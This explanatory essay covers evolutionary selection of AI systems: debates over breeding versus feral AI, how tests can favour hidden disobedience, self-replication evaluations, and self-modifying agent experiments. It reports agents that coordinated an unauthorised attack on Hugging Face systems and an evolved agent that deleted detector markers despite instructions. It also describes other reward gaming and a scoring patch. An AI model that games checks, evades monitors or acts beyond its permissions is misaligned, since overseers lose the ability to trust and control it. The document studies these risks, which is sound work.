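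This explains who is selecting, but it is less convincing about what they will select, because breeders with different aims may still favour some of the same traits. A bank, a hospital and a fraudster might all prefer an agent that is persuasive and doesn't give up easily.

Boudry also objected that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, which don't affect whether anyone copies it. An agent that can write code and use other computers has more opportunity to affect whether it is copied, so its ability matters more for control.

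In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argued that breeders would have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that deception could give AI systems leverage over people. They cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, acknowledging that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution", but thought it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

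Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that precaution also harms people. He says opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, left tens of thousands of people blind or stunted. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The three authors go further and want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. The two sides agree that feral evolution would be dangerous, but disagree about how close it is and whether breeding is safe in the meantime.

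| | Who controls reproduction | What selection favours | Whether breeders can select for the appearance of obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | People at first, but competition increasingly dictates their choices | Usefulness, and also deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power | Yes, because people reward whatever seems useful or true to them |
| Boudry and Friederich | People, unless AI goes feral | What developers, customers and regulators want | Only if AI systems are already somewhat selfish and developers fail to respond over many generations |
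| Müller and colleagues | People in breeder scenarios, nobody in ecosystem scenarios | Cognitive ability in the first, whatever spreads in the second | Yes, because tests of behaviour can miss rare failures |

### Selecting for the appearance of obedience

Unlike a dog, an AI system might know what its breeder is looking for, and could behave well during tests for that reason. Boudry and Friederich find this objection close to circular, because a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. For natural selection to be responsible, the selfishness would also have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

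The charge of circularity is too strong, because selection needs only some initial variation, whatever its source. Not every misleading trait requires a selfish motive, either. Hendrycks observes that people who train a model reward the answers they believe to be true, so a model that repeats their mistakes scores better than one that corrects them. Flattery can spread this way among models with no goals of their own.

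The following example shows why the demand for growth over many generations is a better objection. Suppose developers test a population containing three kinds of agent and discard every agent they catch misbehaving.

| Kind of agent | Share before the test | Fraction caught | Share after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 80% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Openly disobedient | 15% | 90% | 1.7% |
| Disobedient, but well behaved when tested | 5% | 5% | 5.5% |

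The test works well, but it raises pretenders' share of the disobedient agents from a quarter to about three quarters. Pretenders still become less common relative to obedient agents, because the test occasionally catches a pretender and never catches an obedient agent. More rounds would slowly eliminate the pretenders.

Pretenders need some other advantage to displace obedient agents. If they also get 10% more copies, perhaps because they cheat on another measure, their fitness relative to obedient agents is 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045. They would become as common as the obedient agents after about 63 rounds. Selection for apparent obedience therefore doesn't produce deception by itself, but it can fail to stop deception that has other advantages. Harris has since analysed deception in a model of programs that design their successors.

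Müller and colleagues call behavioural testing "phenotypic", after the biologists' word for an organism's observable traits, and worry that it will miss rare catastrophes. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but a million tasks in use would produce about a hundred. Boudry replies that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years. That is true, but a dangerous dog can harm only the people near it, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy.

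Boudry also denies that current models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mislead predators leaves more offspring as a result, but he thinks a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives. Models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, and they will write like a villain if someone puts them in a story about one.

However, Boudry argued in his earlier essay that deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. If so, a model's influence on later models does depend on whether anyone detects its deception. Companies that remove only the deception they detect would be running the test in the table above.

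### Whether any AI reproduces outside human control

The disagreement about timing depends partly on evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on the separate steps of self-replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps the copy running. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world at that time.

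Those two findings are compatible, because a model has to complete every step. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. If it could try each step up to three times, that would rise to about 72%. Success on individual steps is therefore a poor guide to success on the whole task unless we also know how often the model can retry and what happens when somebody notices.

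#### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

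A reader of Boudry's second essay argued that this erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI, since the agents had protected themselves and replicated in a functional sense. But taking unauthorised action is different from reproducing outside human control. A dog that escapes and steals food has disobeyed its owner, but it would start a feral population only if it bred and its descendants survived and bred without the owner's help.

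Evidence of feral AI would similarly have to show that unauthorised copies made further copies. For natural selection, the copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions. METR's findings establish that the agents acted together without permission, but not that they produced a self-sustaining line of descendants. If a copy runs briefly and disappears, it leaves no descendants for selection to act on.

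The incident may still show a kind of cultural transmission among agents that people had started and could stop. If some agents joined because of what others had posted, the plan spread by what Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman called horizontal transmission, without any agent having to reproduce.

#### Looking for a lineage

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply to Boudry, proposed a way to recognise the change before it is complete. They would have regulators check each AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

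- It can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some pressure favours certain variants, whether it comes from test scores, sales or the ability to avoid detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

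Agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools already have the second and third properties. Almost any commercial system has the fourth, through test scores or sales, and many agents can browse the web. Whether such a system can become what Rana and Singh call a lineage would then depend on the first property. They recommend that developers keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools, and that no agent be able to acquire computers or deploy itself without supervision.

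This list suits self-redesigning artefacts better than a test of intelligence would. A program that only makes exact copies of itself can multiply in the wild but can't evolve there. Boudry and Friederich say this is true of most computer viruses. A program that also edits its copies would supply its own variation.

#### If control fails

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in April that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one feral copy in a million is resistant, and in each round defenders delete 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. If the survivors multiply at the same rate between rounds, the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows 500-fold each round. After three rounds, more than 99% of the copies are resistant.

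The result depends on population size. If there are only a thousand copies when defenders begin, probably none of them is resistant, and the first round may leave just one survivor. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it starts early, unless the program can work out for itself how to resist.

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and expects an arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites is reasonable as long as AI systems need people to run the power stations, but researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describe AI systems and people as competitors for shared resources, and a competitor can survive without its rival. Boudry admits that our ancestors hunted several large animals to extinction, but he expects feral AI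 to face a stronger opponent than those animals were, because people would have domesticated AI systems on their side.

One of Boudry's readers pointed out that a feral AI system would not start out wild. Feral dogs are descended from pets and still wag their tails. How long such tameness would last depends on how quickly generations pass. If less tame individuals leave 1% more descendants, their numbers relative to tame ones double about every 70 generations. That takes about two centuries for dogs that breed every three years, but about three days for a program that copies itself once an hour and whose copies vary in tameness.

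## Programs that rewrite or copy themselves, 2025 and 2026

Both sides in the dispute over breeding drew their examples largely from dogs, crops and bacteria, none of which edits its own design. By 2025 some programs were editing theirs, and researchers could record every parent, offspring and change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, since even an extra testing tool may help one agent and confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. Its system makes the change first and then measures how many programming tasks the changed program solves.

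A coding agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which supplies tools and instructions. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. The system produced 80 more agents over 80 rounds and stored the working ones in an archive with the first.

Each round begins with a random draw for the next parent. If an agent solves a fraction α of its test tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the draw is

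w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls with every working child, which stops the search from returning to the same agent again and again. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
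|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |

The best agent already has four working children, so it is not the most likely to be chosen as the next parent. Even the worst agent has about one chance in six. Fitness therefore depends on an agent's history as well as its ability. Agents never leave the archive, so selection acts only on which of them reproduce.

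Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. A model that never evolves therefore decides what to change, though Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting agents diagnose themselves. o1 also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have passed on the answers. The researchers inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

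On SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140. The system keeps every child that runs and can edit code, however low its score. The score affects only how often the child later becomes a parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because both benchmarks are dated and Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench had probably been in the models' training data. But the language model behind the agents stayed the same throughout each run, so the rise came from the code around it.

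Some agents gained a tool that replaced a single passage instead of a whole file. Others learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. How a change was implemented mattered as much as the idea behind it. Li and colleagues point out that two agents both tried to add finer-grained editing, but one solved 23.3% of its tasks and the other 40.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the evolved agents with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the gain with a different model was little more than one percentage point. The researchers took both results as evidence of general improvement, but the second suggests that the Polyglot agents had adapted largely to the model they evolved with.

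### Runs without self-modification or the archive

The researchers also tested versions of the system with a part removed. The first agent scored 20% on SWE-bench and 14% on the smaller set of Polyglot tasks used here.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
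| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, there is a single line of successors in which each working child replaces its parent, even if it scores worse. Nearly all the change therefore falls under the transmission term of the Price equation. Eighty rounds of deliberate edits raised the score by three points on one benchmark and left it unchanged on the other. The edits here were not reliable enough to accumulate without selection, although designed improvements can in principle far outweigh it.

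The version in which the first agent makes all the changes has an archive and selection, but the agent doing the programming never improves. The full system scored 10 or 11 points higher than this version, which is the best evidence in the experiment that self-redesign helped. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of 10 points is probably not due to chance. But a run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either reduced version, so extra spending may explain part of the lead.

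A second result is more direct evidence on whether the agents became better at making changes. In the full SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. When the first agent made all the changes, only 26 could. The number was also 26 in the run without the archive, even though those agents did modify themselves, so self-modification apparently helped only when selection supplied good parents.

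The archive also kept agents that looked like failures. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent, as some successful lines in Avida had. Always selecting the current best would have ended those lines.

The design assumes that an agent good at programming tasks is also good at redesigning agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its clade, the biologists' word for an ancestor and all its descendants. By this measure, an agent that solves 30% of its tasks could be a better parent than one that solves 50%, if the first agent's descendants solve 60% and the second's all do poorly.

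### An agent that gamed the measure

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop inventing test results. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that every test had passed, when it had run nothing. The researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

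Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by catching and removing some of the invented output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, it had deleted the code that inserted them, so the detector had nothing to find even if the model still invented results.

The agents could not see the detector's code while they modified themselves. Hiding the code reduced this kind of gaming, compared with runs where it was visible, but did not eliminate it.

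Like flattery, such a change can spread without any wish to deceive, and a more productive search will find such variants sooner. Lo and Zhao prove a version of this for their model, where trying more variants against a wrong target leads a system to the wrong behaviour faster, even while its measured performance improves.

### AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve some code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

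The research agent can see one score while it works, but its grade comes from a private score on data it never sees. A rewrite survives only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so none can get a better grade by using a bigger budget.

In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a commercial agent that Weco AI had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

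The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grades are noisy. Suppose that all 100 versions were equally good and their grades differed only by luck. The first would set a record, and the k-th would beat all earlier ones with probability 1/k. The expected number of later records is then

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

So about four "improvements" would appear even if nothing had improved. Tests that played no part in the selection are more convincing. Srikanth and colleagues used four, including one on making a weather-forecasting model faster or more accurate, a subject absent from the selection tasks. The final agent beat the original on all four and matched or exceeded the commercial agent. But an earlier version beat the final one on two of the tests, so the later changes did not improve performance on every test.

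#### Who did the redesigning

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. In the main run, however, the commercial agent wrote all the rewrites and never changed, so the research agent did not redesign itself. The run resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent makes all the changes.

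The researchers tested whether an evolved agent could take over the rewriting. They used the best agent from the first 50 steps in three runs and the commercial agent in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The evolved agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps and the commercial one after about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call either better. Handing over the rewriting caused no obvious loss, but it also brought no clear gain that could start a cycle of acceleration.

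#### What the rewrites changed

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and reread its full history at every step. The final agent switched among five strategies, periodically tried a different strategy on its best solution, and read a short summary instead of the history. Its prompts were typically about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

The agent also acquired a rule meant to avoid solutions with a lucky high score. When the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it had never changed which solution the agent picked. The rule resembles the knob under the tobacco pipe that Butler's character describes, although the knob had once been useful. A useless feature can spread if it arrives in the same program as useful ones, and Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter.

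Unlike the agent that deleted its markers, the evolved research agents gamed their measure less than the original. The researchers asked agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the code was still faster inside a larger program. The rate of gaming was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the evolved agents and 39% for the commercial agent. The test covered only 38 cases, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible for the drop. Hiding the private score from the agent probably helped, and the final agent's instructions also include a reminder that it will be scored on hidden data.

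One rewrite affected the evaluation itself. A scoring program crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented this. The repair was reasonable, but it shows that the evaluation was not securely separated from the agent. A different patch could have quietly raised the score in the same way.

### Which parts stay fixed

Both systems rewrite code, but neither trains a new language model, so neither designs a complete successor.

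| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE², main run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and working methods | Can change | Can change |
| Agent that writes the changes | Can change, because each parent edits itself | Fixed |
| Source of proposals for changes | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language models | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed, though one agent disabled the markers that a test relied on | Fixed, apart from the patch to a scoring program |
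| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues kept their selection procedure fixed, partly because evolving it as well could take exponentially more computing. The procedure is ordinary code, so an agent could in principle edit it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, do let agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

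The fixed parts limit these systems and also keep them changing. The outer program requires a new version in every round, so an agent cannot spread by staying the same.

### Language models that copy themselves

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied what happens when success depends mainly on copying, as it did in Tierra. His replicators were tiny language models in a sandbox without network access. Some passed on a written description of themselves, and others mutated copies of their weights, the numbers set during training.

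#### Random changes and better copying

In a first test, Hintze followed a line of models for three generations and examined 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 descriptions, 43 were exact copies and 17 contained errors, all of them lethal. In the full Darwin Gödel Machine run, about half of the edits produced an agent that could still edit code. The two studies used different tests for a working offspring, but the contrast supports Farmer and Belin's view that design is a better source of variation than chance.

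Errors were harmless when they fell in text that the computer ignored, and later generations inherited them. Hintze then tested whether selection could improve copying, using a version in which some errors altered the model's settings without breaking it. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A hundred models received equal shares of computing time, and those that copied more accurately or with less computation left more working offspring.

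After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying had reached 92%. Two mutations, each of which disabled two settings at once, account for the rise, and every working model in the last generation carried both. The population had nearly gone extinct earlier, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of the three generations after the start.

An earlier population had died out because Hintze chose parents by how fast they copied themselves. One mutant copied very fast because it barely trained its offspring, and in one generation it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation. Speed had stopped measuring what the researcher wanted, as had the perfect score of the agent that deleted its markers.

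#### What selection ignores

Hintze also followed single lines of descent that carried extra material. In one, a short story that the models copied but never used shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 over 300 steps, and its meaning drifted. In another, 26 of 100 stored facts changed. A third line carried instructions for a simple game of catching blocks. Selection acted on those instructions, and they became perfect after 107 steps. Meanwhile, the part that introduced variation also mutated and could no longer produce three of its twelve symbols.

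Material that is not under selection therefore decays even in a lineage that is adapting well. A safety instruction that didn't affect which versions left descendants could decay in the same way, unless something else protected it from change.

#### Collapse and freezing

The models that inherited mutated weights did worse. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, and selected them by their performance on the same game. The working models at first handled half of the blocks correctly and improved on average only to between 57% and 60%.

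At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Biologists call this mutational meltdown. Twelve other populations survived by disabling their own mutation, after which they made exact copies of themselves and stopped adapting.

A variant that copies itself perfectly can no longer improve, but selection favours it because more of its offspring work. Suppose that 10% of an ordinary parent's offspring carry a lethal mutation, while none of the variant's do. The variant then leaves 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many working offspring. If it starts as 1% of the population, it will make up half after about 44 generations.

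Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero. All 80 populations under that rule died out, either through meltdown or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

Selection often lowers mutation rates in organisms too, but they stay above zero because more accurate copying takes time and energy, and because genetic drift limits how far selection can reduce them. A program's mutation rate can fall to zero, so selection for accurate copying can end evolution altogether. This complicates the fear that feral AI would quickly lose its tameness. Programs that copied themselves in the wild might lose the variation they would need to become less tame, although a changing environment could favour those that kept some.

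These results come from very small models and a narrow range of designs. Hintze also had a small but real language model teach a new one. On standard tests, the new model recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. He concluded that evolving a population of good copies this way was infeasible for now.

### How much of AI development AI does

The experiments do not change the weights of capable language models. Companies replace those weights when they train new models, though, and their existing models now do part of that work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic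 measured.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model judged the degree of automation. If the models overrated or underrated their own part in the work, the result would be biased.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work Claude does, and that share could grow without better or faster results. The figure does suggest that the source of variation in this line of models is changing, though people still supervise the work.

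### The systems compared

Whether variation is deliberate does not determine whether the process producing it can change. The rewrites in AIDE² were deliberate, but the agent that wrote them stayed the same. Hintze's models varied blindly, yet selection changed how much they varied.

| System | Variation | Inheritance | Source of fitness | Who selects | Can the process of variation change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
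| Tierra | Random errors | Strong: copied code | Copies made before deletion | Nobody, within Ray's rules | Hardly: Ray set the error rates |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Edits by the parent, on a fixed model's advice | Strong: the parent's code plus the edit | Test scores, reduced by the number of working children | A rule that researchers wrote | Partly: the editor evolves, but its adviser does not |
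| AIDE², main run | Edits by an unchanging agent | Strong: the best version's code plus the edit | Private scores on research tasks | A rule that researchers wrote | No |
| Hintze's population with inherited descriptions | Random copying errors | Weak at first, then strong | Working offspring within a computing budget | Nobody, within Hintze's rules | Yes: copying became more accurate |
| Hintze's populations with inherited weights | Random changes to weights | Strong, but errors accumulate | Score in a simple game, if the model can reproduce | A rule that Hintze wrote | Yes: twelve populations switched mutation off |
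| Claude's development at Anthropic | Design work by people and Claude | Partial: reused methods, code and data | Usefulness to the company and its customers | People | Yes: Claude does a growing share of the work |

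## Equations for systems that design their descendants, 2026

The main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² were too short to show which lines of self-designing programs would prevail over thousands of generations, or how quickly they would improve. In April 2026, Harris, at University College London, published a mathematical model of which lines prevail. In November, Lo and Zhao, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a mathematical model of how fast the lines adapt.

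### A tree of possible designs

Harris starts from a standard model in biology, in which each genotype multiplies according to its fitness and random mutation turns some of its offspring into other genotypes. Without mutation, average fitness can never fall. Ronald Fisher proved this in 1930, and it follows from the Price equation if the trait z is fitness itself:

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

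For example, if 80 devices leave one descendant each and 20 leave 1.5 each, average fitness is 1.1 and its variance is 0.04. With exact copying, the average rises by 0.04/1.1, or about 0.036. Because variance can't be negative, average fitness can't fall when copying is exact.

With mutation, even the fittest genotype may lose. Its offspring differ slightly from it, and if small differences are very harmful, most of them do badly. When fitness falls away from its peak in a bell curve, the long-run growth factor of a population living around the peak is

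peak fitness × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where d is the number of traits that mutate, and ν is large if mutations are large compared with the width of the peak. With two traits, a narrow peak of height 2, where ν is 1, gives a growth factor of 0.76. A broad peak of height 1.5, where ν is 0.01, gives 1.36, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and according to Harris, experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

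Biological mutation is roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a balance between mutation and selection. A program that designs its successor may change nearly everything at once, and the number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Even though nearly all of these programs crash or do nothing, the chance that a lineage returns to an earlier design is negligible. Harris therefore replaces mutation with a tree that grows in one direction. Each program is a point on the tree, with branches leading to the successors it might design.

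Fitness, f, is again the computing that people allocate to a program's descendants. If program m designs program n with probability Q, the amount of n in the next generation is

y′(n) = Q × f(m) × y(m)

where y(m) is the present amount of m. One unit of a program with a fitness of 2, which designs X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, therefore leaves 1.4 units of X and 0.6 of Y. People control f but not Q, which depends only on how the program runs.

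In the simplest tree, every program has exactly one possible successor. If the first program has a fitness of 2 and every redesign halves fitness, fitness will fall for ever. There is no selection in a single line of successors, and Fisher's theorem doesn't apply because no program copies itself.

Harris concedes that it seems odd for an intelligent program to design a less capable successor, but a drop in fitness may be a necessary step towards something better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had two such drops in its ancestry. A program could also misjudge its own designs. The example shows only that self-design alone doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise, not that fitness is likely to fall.

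### Lineage exponents

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its descendants' fitness. In the table below, program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Each starts with one unit of computing.

| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
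| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 84% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99.4% |

Program A's line triples immediately and then stops growing. Program B's line is larger from the third generation on, even though A's own fitness is higher than B's.

Harris captures the difference with the lineage exponent, the long-run average growth factor per generation of a program's descendants. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s goes to infinity. This root is about 1.12 for A and 1.87 for B after 10 generations, and about 1.01 and 1.99 after 100. The exponents are 1 and 2, so A's early success makes no difference in the long run.

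The exponent averages fitness arithmetically within a generation and geometrically across generations, so a line can survive many bad designs in one generation more easily than a generation in which every design is bad. If half of each working program's successors have a fitness of 4 and the other half fail completely, the line still doubles every generation. But if every successor has the same fitness, and that fitness alternates between 4 and ¼ from one generation to the next, the line doesn't grow in the long run.

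The exponent is a kind of potential that redesign can preserve or reduce but never increase, because a descendant's line is part of its ancestor's line. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first redesign raises or lowers fitness by 0.5, and each later one changes it by half as much as the one before. A line that always improves approaches a fitness of 2. A line that first drops to 0.5 can never get above 1, and its share of the population falls towards zero.

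In this example, redesigns don't change fitness on average, because the improvements and setbacks cancel. Selection therefore accounts for the whole rise in average fitness, even though programs design all the variants.

Lines with equal exponents can change in size differently. If one line has a constant fitness of 1 and another has fitnesses of ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, both exponents are 1. Yet the line with rising fitness shrinks to a hundredth of its original size in 99 generations, while the other stays the same size. Some lines have no exponent because their fitness alternates between high and low for longer and longer periods.

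Nobody can observe an endless line of descent, so researchers who want to use the idea need a substitute. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the test results of an agent's descendants to estimate how likely the agent's line is to succeed. It chooses which agent to develop next by making a random draw from each estimate, so an agent with few tested descendants, whose estimate is very uncertain, can still be chosen. This estimate is a practical counterpart to the lineage exponent, but it averages a limited number of scores instead of compounding growth over generations.

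### Locked copies

Harris then looks for conditions that keep fitness from declining. One is that every program has at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If f* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs on the tree can reach, the population's long-run growth factor is then at least ηf*. If η is 0.1 and f* is 20, the population at least doubles in an average generation. But its average fitness may rise and fall forever.

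A stricter condition, η-locking, prevents this. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and all its descendants are locked copies too. The next table adds locked copies, with η = 0.1, to the unbranched line whose fitness halves at every redesign.

| Generation | Fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking | Share of locked copies of the first program |
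|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.71 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.92 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 99.8% |

Average fitness falls for two generations and then recovers because copies of the first program outgrow its inferior successors. If a later program had reached a fitness of 5, its locked copies would have taken over instead. Harris proves that under η-locking, if fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to f* and nearly all programs end up with a fitness close to f*.

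The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive served a similar purpose, but unlike locked programs, the archived agents could keep producing new designs. Harris also proves that the share of locked programs approaches 100%. The condition that guarantees high fitness therefore ends most self-redesign, as happened in Hintze's populations that switched off their own mutation. The shrinking minority of unlocked programs can still find improvements.

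The guarantee is also limited because f* covers only designs that the first program's line has some chance of producing. A much better program may exist that no member of the line would ever design. The theorem sets no time limit either, so a line with a one-in-a-billion chance of making some crucial step could take a very long time to make it.

If fitness has no upper limit, even locking is not enough to ensure that most programs work. In a hypothetical line, each new program is so much fitter than the last that its successors far outnumber all earlier programs. Of those successors, 10% are locked copies, 1% are the next great improvement and 89% don't work. Average fitness soars, yet in every generation almost 89% of all programs are useless. Harris suggests that a limit on fitness may help keep such a process safe, and people could impose one by capping how much computing any program's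 descendants receive.

### Usefulness and deception

People may allocate a lot of computing to a program that isn't good for them. Harris therefore treats usefulness as a separate quantity that fitness predicts only on average. If average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower bound, then under η-locking and bounded fitness it converges to the usefulness of programs with the highest fitness. Those programs may not be very useful, for example if people allocate computing to whichever programs flatter them most.

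If there is no limit to the harm a program can do, rising fitness doesn't rule out disaster. Suppose the share of dangerous programs halves in every generation, but each dangerous program can do three times as much harm as one in the previous generation. Expected harm then rises by half each generation. After ten generations it is about 58 times as high as at the start, although dangerous programs are only about a thousandth as common.

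Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. Again under η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions then rise to their highest reachable values. If capability contributes at most 10 and deception at most 2, the most capable honest programs have a fitness of 10 and equally capable deceivers have 12. Deceivers that begin as one program in a thousand become the majority after 38 generations.

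This assumes that deception doesn't reduce capability, and that each evolves without affecting the other. If the best deceivers used so much computing on deception that their capability contributed only 7, their fitness would be 9 and the honest programs would win. It also assumes that deception increases fitness. If companies catch and retrain enough deceptive models, as Boudry expects, deception's contribution to fitness is negative, and by the same mathematics it would disappear. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether breeding produces deceivers, because that depends on deception's contribution to fitness, which has to come from outside the model.

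Harris provisionally recommends allocating computing power according to automated tests of well-defined tasks, because human judges are open to persuasion. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as the agent that deleted its markers did. Automated tests remove the reward for persuading a judge, but people can still misunderstand what a program does.

### Selection, learning and search

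Lo and Zhao's model describes how quickly a population recovers after its environment changes. Suppose, for example, that a plant produces two kinds of seed, one that survives only in wet years and one that survives only in dry years. If 80% of years are wet, a line that produces only wet-year seeds does best in most years but dies out in the first dry one. The line that grows fastest in the long run makes 80% of its seeds the wet-year kind and 20% the dry-year kind.

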